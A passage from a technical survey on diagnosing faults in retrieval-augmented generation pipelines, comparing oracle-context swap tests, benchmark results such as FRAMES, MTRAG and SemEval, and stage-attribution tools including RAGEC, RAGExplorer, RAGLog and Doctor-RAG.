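| Retrieved context | 67% | 52 points | What retrieval adds now |
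| Ideal reordering | 74% | 7 points | Roughly the most a better reranker could add |
| Oracle context | 80% | 6 points | The cost of evidence the retriever missed |

The other 20% are questions that the generator got wrong even with good evidence, plus any with a faulty reference answer. In Trappolini and colleagues' experiment, such cases still accounted for 9 to 15 points after ideal reordering.

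The earlier estimate for this pipeline was 85% with perfect retrieval, assuming the generator handled the repaired questions as well as the others. The oracle run tests that assumption and shows that perfect retrieval adds 13 points here rather than the estimated 18.

A better generator might add fewer than 20 points today, because some of those questions also lack evidence in the ordinary run. To measure the gain, the engineer gives the logged contexts to a stronger generator.

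Each increase is also a net figure. A gain of seven points, or 14 questions, could mean that the swap fixed 20 answers and broke six. Those six are worth reading because they may show a side effect that isn't visible in the average.

The no-context run needs particular care because the usual instruction to answer only from the context makes no sense when there is none. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) found that a generator was about six points more accurate with no context than with its normal search results. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" without context and "Not enough information" with it. Given true but off-topic passages with the usual instruction, the model abstained in all 147 runs, so it was following the instruction even when it could answer correctly without context, rather than being confused by the passages.

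A drop from the first run to the second may therefore come from the prompt. Running the ordinary prompt with off-topic passages shows how much of the drop the prompt causes.

### Two retrievers and four generators

Ideal components show how much a system could improve, but an engineer has to choose among real ones. Ru and colleagues ran each of their retrievers with each of their generators, so their results let us compare replacing the retriever with replacing the generator. The table gives RAGChecker's F1 for whole answers, averaged over ten subjects. E5-Mistral is an embedding model.

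| Generator | BM25 | E5-Mistral | Gain from E5-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 42.1 | 45.0 | 2.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 42.9 | 45.7 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.3 | 50.2 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4 | 50.3 | 52.7 | 2.4 |

Replacing BM25 with E5-Mistral, the better retriever, raised every generator's score by 2.4 to 3.9 points. Replacing Llama 3 8B with GPT-4 raised scores more, by 8.2 points with BM25 and 7.7 with E5-Mistral.

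If these two changes acted independently, making both would add 2.9 + 8.2 = 11.1 points. The actual increase, from 42.1 to 52.7, is 10.6. The difference of −0.5, called the **interaction**, is probably too small to mean anything.

A clearly negative interaction suggests that one component was making up for the other's weakness. GPT-4's lead over Llama 3 70B was 4.0 points with BM25 but 2.5 with E5-Mistral. With BM25, 3.4% of GPT-4's claims were correct but absent from the retrieved passages, compared with 1.7% for Llama 3 70B. With E5-Mistral, these figures fell to 1.4% and 0.8%. GPT-4 was apparently filling some of BM25's gaps from memory, so it gained less from a better retriever.

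A positive interaction means that each repair helps more when the other is also made. The nine questions in the earlier example that needed both a better search and a better generator would produce one.

The generator seems to be the bottleneck in this grid, but that depends on the alternatives. For someone using Llama 3 8B with BM25, switching to Mixtral would add just 0.8 points, so if Mixtral were the only other generator available, the retriever would look like the bottleneck. E5-Mistral raised claim recall from 74.0% to 83.5%, which left more than half of the missing facts still missing. The grid ranks only the replacements that Ru and colleagues tried, and a new embedding model or a cheaper generator could change the ranking.

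Which component to upgrade first also depends on cost. A new retriever usually means converting the whole collection into vectors again, while a larger generator raises the price of every answer. Suppose the new retriever costs an extra $300 a month and the larger generator an extra $2,000. For a system that starts with BM25 and Llama 3 8B, the retriever then costs about $103 a month per point of F1 gained, and the generator about $244. The retriever is the better first purchase, even though the generator raises F1 more.

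### FRAMES

Some benchmarks have these comparisons built in. Krishna, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Fact, Fetch, and Reason*, introduced FRAMES, a set of 824 questions that each require between two and 15 Wikipedia articles. One asks how many times faster the second-fastest bird in the Americas is than the fastest human. They tested two Gemini models, which are now very old:

| Context | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
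|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 26.3% |
| Two articles from BM25 | 45.2% | 28.8% |
| Four articles from BM25 | 47.4% | 31.5% |
| All the necessary articles | 72.9% | 66.5% |

For Gemini 1.5 Pro, BM25 added less than seven points, and the oracle articles added another 25.5. BM25 was a very weak retriever for these questions, since its first four results contained only 15% of the necessary articles. The model still got 27% of the questions wrong with every article in its prompt. About 80% of those errors involved calculations, tables or a final step such as converting a year to Roman numerals, and better retrieval would not fix them.

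Pro led Flash by 14.5 points without context and by 15.9 with four BM25 articles, but by only 6.4 with the oracle articles. Much of its advantage was probably knowledge that a good search could have supplied. An operator who compared the two models with a poor retriever might pay for the larger one unnecessarily.

Oracle context is not a strict upper limit. A version of the pipeline that searched repeatedly scored 66% overall, below the 73% reached with oracle context, but it beat the oracle run on questions with calculations.

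### MTRAG and its shared task

FRAMES can't show how much harm comes from missing evidence and how much from distractors, because its oracle run removes both. *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) adds a condition between ordinary retrieval and the oracle run. Its benchmark has 842 test questions from 110 conversations, which people wrote while using a live RAG system. Many of the questions, such as "its address?" after a question about Apple's chief executive, depend on earlier turns.

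The researchers tested nine generators in three conditions. The first supplied only the reference passages, which annotators had marked as relevant. The second added retrieved passages to make five in total, and the third supplied only the top five search results. The table covers the 426 questions with at most two reference passages. Scores run from 0 to 1 and come from language models that compared each answer with a human-written one.

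| Answers from | Reference passages | Reference plus retrieved | Retrieved only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| People | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

GPT-4o lost 0.05 when the extra passages were added and a further 0.02 when the evidence was no longer guaranteed. For Llama 3.1 405B, the losses were the other way round. With the same search results, then, removing distractors would help GPT-4o more, while more complete evidence would help Llama more. The differences are small, however, and on a second measure, based on overlap in wording and meaning, both models lost more from the extra passages than from the loss of guaranteed evidence. Even with perfect passages, both scored far below the human answers.

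*MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer models on 666 harder questions, including some that were vague or that the documents could not answer. Switching from reference passages to search results lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.76 to 0.65, while Granite 4 Tiny, the weakest model with reference passages, stayed at 0.50. A weak generator can hide the value of better retrieval because it can't use the evidence. GPT-OSS-120B was also one of the judges, which may have raised its own scores.

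#### The SemEval competition

SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing contests, based a 2026 competition on MTRAG, with separate tasks for retrieval, generation from reference passages and the full pipeline. Upadhyay and colleagues describe a similar division at TREC 2025. When a team enters all three tasks, its results work as a rough substitution test.

Lupart, Mekonnen and colleagues (2026), in *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, report coming second of 38 teams in retrieval but 20th of 29 with the full pipeline. They also came 23rd of 26 when the organisers supplied the passages, so retrieval can't have been the main problem. They blame the lack of special handling for unanswerable questions. Similarly, Athanasiou, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), who won the retrieval task, say in *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2026 Task 8* that their system's main bottleneck was judging whether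 a question is answerable, rather than finding more evidence.

The team that placed third in retrieval came 15th with its full pipeline, but this result is harder to explain because the team did not enter the middle task. In *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, Meng and Ilvovsky (2026) examined the questions on which their search did worst. For 86% of these, the final ten results contained no relevant passage. Meng and Ilvovsky conclude that the first search needs more work than the reranker. But the reranker had selected those ten results from 100 candidates. If it had ranked a relevant passage 40th, they would have counted that as a failed search. Reordering the 100 candidates to put any relevant passages first would show which component was at fault.

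The winning score was 0.783 with reference passages and 0.586 for the full pipeline. This large gap may not be due to retrieval alone, because different teams achieved the two scores and the tasks differ in other ways.

Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues (2026) won the task with reference passages. In *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, they found that all 97 unanswerable questions, 19% of the total, came with no passages. A program could get full marks on these questions by detecting the empty context and replying that it had no answer. Their system did so, although it also did slightly better than any single model on answerable questions. In the full pipeline, an unanswerable question comes with plausible but useless search results, so abstaining is much harder.

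Swapping the passages also changes the scoring. The official score combines Ragas's faithfulness score with two comparisons to a reference answer. On the original MTRAG questions, IBM's *MTRAGEval* lists GPT-4o at 0.60 with reference passages and 0.53 with search results. But the score for the human-written answers also falls, from 0.89 to 0.81, although their text is identical in both conditions. The evaluators checked these answers against different passages, which supported them less when some of the original evidence was missing.

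The same problem can make retrieved passages look better than perfect ones. Without the adjustment for unanswerable questions, Lupart and colleagues measured a faithfulness of 0.59 with reference passages and 0.80 with their own search results. They attribute this to using the same language model as reranker and generator. The empty contexts are probably a larger cause, since nothing in an empty context can support a claim. If the answers to those 97 questions scored 0 and the rest averaged 0.80, the overall score would be 0.65, which would account for about three-quarters of the gap. Correctness is therefore safer than faithfulness for measuring the effect of a change in context.

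### Why a swap can mislead

Oracle contexts are usually shorter and cleaner than real search results. *QO-Bench* (2026) keeps the generator fixed and attributes the whole gap between a search method and an oracle run to the search method. But an oracle run both supplies the missing evidence and removes every distractor, while a better retriever might only supply the evidence. Banerjee and colleagues give a similar warning about their own comparison, because the text guaranteed to contain the evidence differed from the text they searched.

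Researchers have tried several controls for this. *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (2026) includes a run that tests the effect of length by placing the oracle passage in the middle of irrelevant text. *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG* (2025) gives each retriever the same number of passages as the oracle context. An operator with logs can probably get the closest match by taking the real prompt and replacing its lowest-ranked irrelevant passage with the missing passage, which leaves the other distractors in place.

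A low oracle score can result from the scoring method as well as from a generator that reads badly. In *Comprehensive Comparison of RAG Methods Across Multi-Domain Conversational QA* (2026), F1 stayed below 40% on most datasets even with the correct context. Some of that shortfall may come from F1 itself, which can penalise a correct answer for its length or wording. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) checked for this kind of error. Given an oracle passage, a 7-billion-parameter model got 14.6% of previously unknown answers right, or about 21% after an adjustment for differences in format. In 61% of its failures, the reply had almost nothing to do with the passage, so most of the failures were real.

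A better retriever can bring stronger distractors. When Ru and colleagues replaced BM25 with E5-Mistral, relevant noise sensitivity rose by 1.3 to 2.7 points for all four generators, although this measure probably counts some true claims as errors. Hallucinations also fell, so the answers became slightly more precise overall. With a more easily distracted generator, the errors from distractors could outweigh the drop in hallucinations and make a real improvement in retrieval appear worthless.

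The old component also has an unfair advantage if someone has spent months adjusting the prompt to suit it. Bondarenko and colleagues compared a carefully refined set of instructions with a simpler prompt containing four worked examples. The examples raised Llama 3.3 70B's score on answerable questions by 2.3 points but GLM-4.6's by only 0.4, so a comparison of these two models depends partly on the prompt. A new component should get some tuning too, on questions that are not in the test. This tuning should include the number of passages, since a reranker that puts the evidence first may need only three where the old one needed ten.

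Memorised test questions can also distort the comparison. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that their models had probably seen some of the Wikipedia articles in training. If a new generator has also seen a benchmark's questions and answers, swapping it in will raise the score even if it uses the retrieved passages no better than the old one. Running both generators without context helps reveal this. If the new one is ten points better with context and nine points better without it, most of its advantage probably comes from memory. Testing on recent or private documents reduces the problem.

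Finally, ordinary variation between runs can look like the effect of a swap. *RAG-DIVE* (2026), which generates test conversations automatically, ran its evaluation ten times with 100 conversations each to check how consistent the scores were, and also tested whether they responded to changed settings. An operator can do the same on a smaller scale. If three runs of the unchanged pipeline score 65%, 67% and 69%, and a single run with a new reranker scores 69%, the reranker may have had no effect.

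## Finding the faulty stage from logs and decision rules

Swapping components shows what a repair would achieve, but every swap needs a new run. Several tools instead look for the faulty stage in logs of past runs. They need a list of possible faults and a way of choosing between them.

### The seven failure points

Later tools took many of their labels from *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024). The researchers drew up the list of failure points after building three systems: one that helps PhD students review papers, a tutor for a university course, and a test system for 1,000 biomedical questions.

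| Failure point | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Missing content | The documents don't contain the answer, and the system may answer anyway |
| 2. Missed the top-ranked documents | The answer is in the collection but ranks too low for the retriever to return it |
| 3. Not in context | The retriever finds the answer, but it doesn't reach the prompt |
| 4. Not extracted | The answer is in the prompt, but the generator doesn't give it |
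| 5. Wrong format | The generator ignores an instruction to write, say, a table |
| 6. Incorrect specificity | The answer is too general or too detailed for the user |
| 7. Incomplete | The answer omits information that was in the prompt |

The first four show where the information got lost, while the last three mostly describe what is wrong with the answer. None of them covers badly cut passages.

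*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* fills that gap with 16 error types: three in chunking (cutting documents into passages), three in retrieval, two in reranking and eight in generation. In one chunking error, the question was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer referred to the Philippines only as "the country", so the retriever gave it a low score. This error is failure point 2 on the older list, which could lead a team to look for a better retriever when cutting the documents differently might be enough.

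Cutting documents into passages can also remove an answer entirely. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the pipeline lost 23 of 500 answers when passages were 80 tokens long and it discarded very short leftovers. At 140 tokens, it lost only three. Someone who starts the diagnosis at the search stage would wrongly attribute all of these losses to the retriever.

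### RAGEC: starting from the generator

The 16-type taxonomy comes with a classifier, RAGEC, that assigns each wrong answer to one stage. A language model first finds the wrong answers by comparing them with reference answers. RAGEC also needs to know which passages contain the evidence, and a model marks them if the dataset doesn't. It then works backwards through the pipeline:

1. If more than half of the needed passages reached the prompt, the fault is in the generator. The same applies if no needed passage exists, since the question is then probably unanswerable.
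2. Otherwise, if the reranker dropped a needed passage that the retriever had found, the fault is in the reranker.
3. Otherwise, a model lists the concepts in the question and looks for them in the needed passages. If fewer than 80% appear, the fault is in the chunking, and if not, it is in the retriever.

The researchers labelled 377 wrong answers by hand with the earliest faulty stage, and RAGEC chose the same stage for 57.8% of them. A language model that judged the stages in forward order matched 47.5% of the labels, and a single prompt containing all the information matched 41.1%. The researchers had traced 161 of the errors to the retriever, so a program that always answered "retriever" would have scored 42.7%, which is more than the single prompt and only 15.1 percentage points less than RAGEC.

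RAGEC also assigns too many errors to the generator. It did so in 122 cases, but the human annotators agreed in only 62 of them and assigned 40 of the others to the retriever. The first rule probably explains some of this, because an error on a question that needs three passages counts as a generator fault even if one of the passages was not retrieved.

In a trial repair, the researchers cut the documents at sentence boundaries and passed more passages to the generator. Wrong answers fell from 832 to 534 out of 3,108. Chunking errors dropped from 239 to 88 and retrieval errors from 262 to 130. Generator errors rose slightly, from 272 to 288, presumably because the generator now received the evidence for some questions but still answered them wrongly. The trial is encouraging, but many engineers would have tried these two changes without any diagnosis.

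### RAGExplorer: starting from the search

Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *RAGExplorer*, present a tool for comparing different settings of a pipeline. It puts each wrong answer through a series of checks in forward order, using Barnett and colleagues' labels, and stops at the first failure:

1. **Answerability.** If the pipeline should have replied that it lacked information, the label is "missing content".
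2. **Format.** If the output breaks the required format, the label is "wrong format".
3. **Retrieval.** If the candidates contain less than 70% of the labelled evidence sentences, the label is "missed the top-ranked documents".
4. **Ranking.** If the prompt contains less than 70% of them, the label is "not in context".
5. **Generation.** If the prompt contains all the evidence, the label is "not extracted". In the remaining cases a language model chooses between "incorrect specificity", "incomplete" and "unknown".

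Because format comes before retrieval, a failed search followed by a badly formatted answer counts as a format error.

Tian and colleagues chose 70% instead of 100% because pipelines often answer correctly from partial evidence. Questions in their benchmark, MultiHop-RAG, need two to four facts. If each fact has one evidence sentence, the lower threshold only affects questions with four facts, which can pass with one missing. Questions with two or three facts still need all their evidence.

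Those are also the only questions RAGExplorer can label "incomplete", because it labels any wrong answer "not extracted" if all the evidence was in the prompt. Barnett and colleagues used "incomplete" for answers that omit something the prompt contained. RAGExplorer uses it only when some evidence is missing from the prompt, so counts of "incomplete" answers from the two sources don't measure the same thing.

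RAGExplorer is more convincing when it compares two settings under the same rules. An expert compared passages that had no overlap with passages that shared 200 tokens with their neighbours. Accuracy, recall and MRR were almost identical. But without overlap, the retriever missed less evidence, and more of the evidence it found didn't reach the prompt, which suggested adding a reranker. The tool also lets the user remove a suspected distractor from the prompt and generate the answer again, which is a swap test on a single question.

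### How the rule changes the verdict

Suppose an employee asks for an overview of parental leave. A full answer needs five facts, each in its own passage: the number of days, the pay, the waiting period, how to apply, and whether parents can split the leave. The retriever misses the passage on splitting the leave, and the reranker drops the one on how to apply. The generator receives the other three and misstates the waiting period.

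The candidates therefore contain 80% of the evidence and the prompt contains 60%. The table shows which component is identified as faulty, depending on how much evidence counts as enough and which end of the pipeline is checked first.

| Evidence that counts as enough | Retriever checked first | Generator checked first |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | Retriever | Reranker |
| At least 70% | Reranker | Reranker |
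| More than half | Generator | Generator |

RAGExplorer's rule identifies the reranker as the faulty stage, and RAGEC's identifies the generator. But all three components failed, and repairing only one would still leave the answer incomplete or wrong.

Operators who use such rules should keep both percentages for every question and recalculate the labels with a few different thresholds. If the most common label changes, the original ranking of the components depended largely on the threshold.

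### How RAGLog works

RAGEC and RAGExplorer both need reference answers and labelled evidence, which live questions don't have. Naveed and colleagues designed RAGLog to work from the logs alone, in five steps:

1. **Record the calls.** Most pipelines use outside services for several stages. A proxy, a program that sits between the pipeline and these services, copies every request and reply without any change to the pipeline's code.
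2. **Assign each call to a stage.** Rules look at the web address, the model name and the format, and a language model handles calls that the rules don't recognise. The rules alone correctly sorted all 80,778 calls from the five test pipelines.
3. **Put the calls into a common format.** If a pipeline searches its own database without an outside call, RAGLog takes the candidates from the reranker's input.
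4. **Check each stage.** Rules look for names, numbers and dates that have dropped out of the query. An embedding model measures, for example, how close the best passage is to the question. A small language model, by default Claude Haiku 5.5, makes five further checks.
5. **Decide.** For each stage, a trained classifier combines the measurements from the whole run into a probability that the stage is faulty. RAGLog flags the stage if the probability reaches a set threshold.

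In one of its checks, the language model traces the evidence through the pipeline. For the parental-leave question, it would identify the number of days for new employees as the evidence needed, then search for that number in the prompt and in the passages the reranker dropped. If the number is in neither place, the retriever is probably at fault. If it is only in the dropped passages, the reranker probably is. In the original example, the number was in the prompt, so the generator is probably at fault.

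The classifiers learned from 1,000 labelled runs of the same five pipelines. Each averages the predictions of three statistical models, with thresholds chosen to keep false alarms at or below 10% for each stage. RAGLog can flag several stages in one run, so in the five-fact example it could in principle report all three faults.

### Results on natural and injected faults

Naveed and colleagues compared RAGLog with two general coding agents that received the same logs and fault definitions. Claude Code used the same small model as RAGLog, and Codex used the stronger GPT-5.5. The table gives F1, which here combines precision (the share of flagged stages that were faulty) with recall (the share of faulty stages that the tool flagged). The researchers introduced the injected faults, while the natural faults arose on their own.

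| Stage | Natural: RAGLog | Claude Code | Codex | Injected: RAGLog | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Embedder | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Retriever | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Reranker | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Generator | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| All stages | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

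On natural faults, RAGLog leads because of its higher recall. It found 78% of the faulty stages, compared with 46% for Claude Code and 40% for Codex, though the two agents raised fewer false alarms. On injected faults, its small lead over Codex could be due to chance.

RAGLog took about five seconds and cost about half a US cent per question. Claude Code and Codex took between 6 and 19 seconds per question across both tests. On natural runs, Claude Code cost about 1.1 cents per question and Codex cost 3.7 cents. On injected runs, Claude Code cost the same as RAGLog, while Codex cost about 11 cents, partly because the agents had to work out the log format again for each small batch.

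RAGLog had an advantage in this comparison because its classifiers were trained on runs labelled by the same kind of LLM judges that produced the test labels, while the agents saw no examples. Some of its lead may come from learning the judges' labelling patterns. When the researchers left one pipeline out of the training and tested on it, RAGLog's F1 fell to 0.67. That was still above both agents, but the labels for this test came from the same judges.

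The unfamiliar log format doesn't seem to explain the agents' results. In a small pilot where the agents received RAGLog's tidied version of the logs, Claude Code's F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.77 and Codex's fell from 0.77 to 0.75, while RAGLog scored 0.81 on the same runs. The agents still missed most generator faults. Detecting these requires comparing each claim in the answer with the context.

The labels are also less reliable for some stages than for others. The two main judges agreed on 94% of stage decisions, but agreement is easy when most stages have no fault. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.72 overall, 0.47 for the rewriter and 0.27 for the embedder, which had ten natural faults. No human checked the test labels, so a low score for the rewriter could come from bad labels or bad detection.

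False alarms matter more in daily use than in this test. RAGLog flagged 84% of the runs with a fault and 13.6% of those without one. Because 37% of the test runs had a fault, most of its alarms were justified. If only 5% of a company's runs were faulty, RAGLog would correctly flag about 42 out of 1,000 runs and wrongly flag about 129, so about three out of four alarms would be false. The operator can raise the thresholds, but RAGLog would then miss more faults.

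### What injected faults can prove

Reading a log can suggest what caused an answer but can't prove it, as *When Failures Propagate* (2026) notes about systems that search repeatedly. Injecting a fault avoids this limitation. Naveed and colleagues' proxy altered one call while the pipeline was running, so the later stages reacted as they would to a real fault. They used only questions on which the original run had no faults, so a new fault most likely came from the alteration.

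Many alterations had no such effect. The judges, who didn't know where the researchers had intervened, looked for a fault at the altered stage:

| Altered stage | Example | Runs | Fault confirmed | Wrong answer after a confirmed fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter | A wrong year in the query | 60 | 60 | 17 |
| Embedder | Half of the query missing | 150 | 150 | 19 |
| Retriever | Evidence removed | 60 | 50 | 49 |
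| Reranker | Evidence moved below the cut-off | 60 | 29 | 26 |
| Generator | Evidence placed among similar passages | 150 | 33 | 17 |

A change to the reranker's output may not affect the answer if another passage contains the same fact. The generator test instead gives a working generator a harder prompt, which it handled in most runs. The table understates how often pipelines withstand these changes, because the researchers favoured confirmed faults when they picked its 480 runs. They had altered 634 runs in all and confirmed 345 faults (54%).

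An experimenter who counts every alteration as a fault will penalise a tool for correctly reporting that nothing went wrong. A confirmed injection shows that a particular fault can cause a wrong answer and whether a tool detects it, but not how often that fault occurs in practice.

Every tool's overall F1 is lower on natural faults than on injected ones, but much of RAGLog's gap comes from the mix of faults. Rewriter and embedder faults made up 56% of the injected set and only 8% of the natural one. Some of these, such as a truncated query or a wrong year, are easy to spot by comparing two lines of text. RAGLog scored 0.79 on retriever faults in both tests, and it did slightly better on natural generator faults than on injected ones. For an operator whose pipeline has no rewriter, the natural scores for the retriever and generator are therefore more useful than the 0.84.

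### Working without reference answers

A log records what the pipeline found, but not what it should have found. From the log alone, RAGLog can't distinguish a failed search from a gap in the collection, or detect that a policy the generator repeated accurately is out of date. It also can't detect the chunking errors in RAGEC's taxonomy, because it starts after the documents have been split and indexed.

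It is hard to say how much this reduces accuracy, because Naveed and colleagues didn't test a version of RAGLog with reference answers, and RAGEC's 57.8% comes from different pipelines, older models and human labels. The closest figure for RAGLog is 78%, the share of faulty runs with wrong answers in which the earliest stage it flagged was the earliest faulty one. That figure measures agreement with LLM judges, which may be easier to achieve than agreement with people.

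In return, RAGLog can examine runs that aren't already known to be faulty. RAGEC and RAGExplorer consider only wrong answers, and *Doctor-RAG* (2026), a repair tool for systems that search in several steps, also starts from known failures. All three would miss the GDPR case, in which the search failed but the answer was correct. When a faulty run still ended in a correct answer, RAGLog identified a faulty stage 71% of the time, compared with 29% for Claude Code and 16% for Codex.

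A few hundred written questions can expose many faults in a RAG system before launch. Barnett and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that validation is feasible only once the system is in operation, because nobody has suitable test data beforehand. After launch, log analysis can help extend the test set. An operator can have people write reference answers for a sample of the flagged runs, plus some unflagged ones to catch what the tool missed, and add these questions to the set.

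## Diagnosing systems that search in several steps

RAGEC and RAGExplorer follow each question through the pipeline once. Many newer systems, usually called agents, work in a loop instead. A language model writes a query, reads the results, then either searches again or answers.

This loop makes faults harder to trace. One run may contain dozens of searches with different queries, so there is no single ranked list to score. An early mistake changes the queries that follow, so one fault can make several later searches look bad. A later search can also repair the mistake, so the answer is correct even though a step failed. These problems may partly explain why retrieval scores predicted answer quality less well when Samuel and colleagues' pipelines generated their own queries.

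### Recall for one step and for the whole run

Suppose an employee asks how many days of parental leave staff at the company's newest office get. The answer depends on three passages: an announcement that the Lisbon office has opened, a list showing that the Iberian division runs it, and that division's leave policy. Two kinds of recall are useful here:

**Step recall** = (passages that the step needed and returned) / (passages that the step needed)

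**Whole-run recall** = (needed passages that at least one step returned) / (all passages that the question needs)

The project page of *BrowseComp-Plus*, a benchmark for search agents, uses the second definition, with documents instead of passages. The two can disagree, as in this invented run:

| Step | Query | Needed | Needed passages returned | Step recall | Whole-run recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
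| 1 | newest office | announcement | none | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | division that runs the Madrid office | division list | announcement and division list | 1 | 2/3 |
| 3 | Iberian division parental leave | leave policy | leave policy | 1 | 1 |

The first search returned an old newsletter that listed Madrid as the newest office, so the second query named the wrong city. The second search still returned the Lisbon announcement, because the announcement happens to mention Madrid too, and the model corrected the mistake. Whole-run recall is 1 and the answer is right, even though step 1 failed completely.

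Suppose that a different division runs the Madrid office and the model overlooks the announcement. The model's third query is then for the wrong division's leave policy, and whole-run recall stops at 2/3. The retriever returned the policy specified in the query, even though the missing passage makes step 3 look faulty.

Measuring each step's recall against all three passages would not help, because even a flawless run that found one passage per step would average only 1/3. But relevance labels cover only the original question, so step recall as defined above requires an engineer to decide what each step needed. The engineer therefore has to judge each step's query before judging its results.

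### A bad query or a failed search

*Doctor-RAG*, first released in April 2026, builds this distinction into its diagnosis. A small language model reads a failed run together with the reference answer and makes three checks in order:

1. **Format.** If the answer means the same as the reference but has different wording, the run has a format error.
2. **Evidence.** If the answer is wrong but the retrieved text was enough to get it right, the run has a reasoning error. In one case, the question was whether Pulandian or Kaiyuan is further south. The agent found passages placing Pulandian in the south of Liaoning province and Kaiyuan in the northeast, and answered "Kaiyuan".
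3. **Queries.** If evidence is missing, the model checks where the names in each query came from. A valid query takes them from the question or earlier results, asks for something relevant and is specific enough. When a valid query fails to bring back the evidence, the run has a retriever error. When the queries rest on invented names or unsupported assumptions, it has a search error.

In the Lisbon example, "newest office" was a valid query, so step 1 has a retriever error. If the model had assumed without checking that Madrid was the newest office and searched for its leave policy, the label would be "search error" instead.

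The rules are less clear when a run contains both a bad query and a valid query that failed. The paper says that the earliest error decides the label, but its written procedure labels the run "retriever error" whenever any valid query failed, even if a bad query came first.

The tool then keeps the steps before the fault and repairs the rest. It either rewrites a badly formatted answer, reasons again from the same evidence, rewords failed queries and retrieves more results, or makes a new search plan. The table shows the share of wrong answers that exactly matched the reference after repair, averaged over three datasets. All runs used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in three agents.

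| Agent | Starting again from scratch | Targeted repair |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 12.2% | 21.8% |
| Search-o1 | 9.8% | 22.5% |
| Search-R1 | 16.6% | 19.8% |

Targeted repair also took roughly half the time or less. Still, about four in five wrong answers stayed wrong, and the comparison is biased towards the tool. Its diagnosis uses the reference answer, which a fresh run doesn't get and a live system doesn't have. For format errors, the tool produces at least ten versions of the answer, and the repair counts as a success if any of them matches. About a quarter of all repairs fixed format errors. Excluding format errors, the pooled repair rate would fall from 20.1% to about 17.5%, which is probably still better than starting again.

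The diagnosis model chose the same error type as a larger model, Qwen3.5-Plus, in 81.3% of 3,131 runs. Always answering "retriever error" would have matched the larger model's choice in 52% of runs. Agreement was lowest for search errors, at 62%, and most disagreements were between search and retriever errors. The larger model also supplied the training labels, so this test measures how well the diagnosis model imitates it, not how often either model is right.

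Confusing search errors with retriever errors did little harm to the repairs. The researchers took 587 runs with a disputed diagnosis and repaired them again using the larger model's labels. The repair rate rose from 17.2% to 19.8% overall, but by only one or two percentage points for search and retriever errors, since both repairs involve new queries. The distinction matters more to an engineer choosing between a better retriever and a better model for writing queries, but the labels are least reliable for this distinction.

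### Inserting a fault and letting the run continue

*When Failures Propagate* (Pothuru, Setty and Vidra, August 2026) describes AgenticRAG-FP, a benchmark that inserts a fault at one step of a run so that the fault's location is certain. The same agent then continues from that point, writing new queries in response to the altered evidence.

In the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered questions that take three steps. The researchers started with runs that had ended in a correct answer. At one step they removed the search results, replaced them with off-topic documents, or added a false or outdated claim. The agent still answered correctly after about 83% of the 584 faults, which left 100 wrong answers to diagnose. They compared three methods:

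- **Coverage** measures how much of the reference answer appears in each step's evidence and picks the earliest step with too little. The researchers adapted it from an idea in *Doctor-RAG*, so its results do not apply to the trained diagnosis model described above.
- **A model judge** reads the whole run and names the earliest step that went wrong.
- **One-step repair** repeats one search on the original documents, leaves the other steps unchanged and asks for a new answer. It starts with step 1 and picks the first step whose repair makes the answer correct.

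The table gives the share of wrong answers for which each method picked the right step.

| Method | Fault at step 1 (43 cases) | Step 2 (36) | Step 3 (21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Model judge | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| One-step repair | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

This method's coverage looks excellent at step 1 only because it picked step 1 in 96% of all cases. The first search in a chain rarely returns the final answer. For example, finding the Lisbon announcement doesn't reveal the number of days, so the method would mark a good search as faulty.

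None of the methods did well overall. Across the 100 cases, coverage was right 39 times, the judge 29 times and one-step repair 41 times. Always picking step 1 would have been right 43 times.

#### Altered facts

A second experiment changed one fact in otherwise relevant evidence, an error that is harder to spot than an empty result. It used two agent models and two datasets and added a fourth method that repairs a step and then regenerates everything after it.

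| Method | Fault at step 1 (91 cases) | Step 2 (51) | Step 3 (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Model judge | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| One-step repair | 0.88 | 0.59 | not tested |
| Repair and regenerate | 0.92 | 0.14 | not tested |

The repair methods tried only the first two steps, so they could not have picked step 3. At step 2, one-step repair scored higher than the judge, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the 17 cases where only one of the two was right, one-step repair was right in 11 (p = 0.33).

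The 0.14 for regeneration is probably due more to the order of the tests than to the method. If the fault is at step 2, repeating step 1 and regenerating the rest also replaces step 2, usually with a clean search, so the answer becomes correct and the method wrongly identifies step 1 as the fault. Testing from the last step backwards should avoid this, because repairing a step after the fault leaves the fault in place. The researchers list reverse order as future work.

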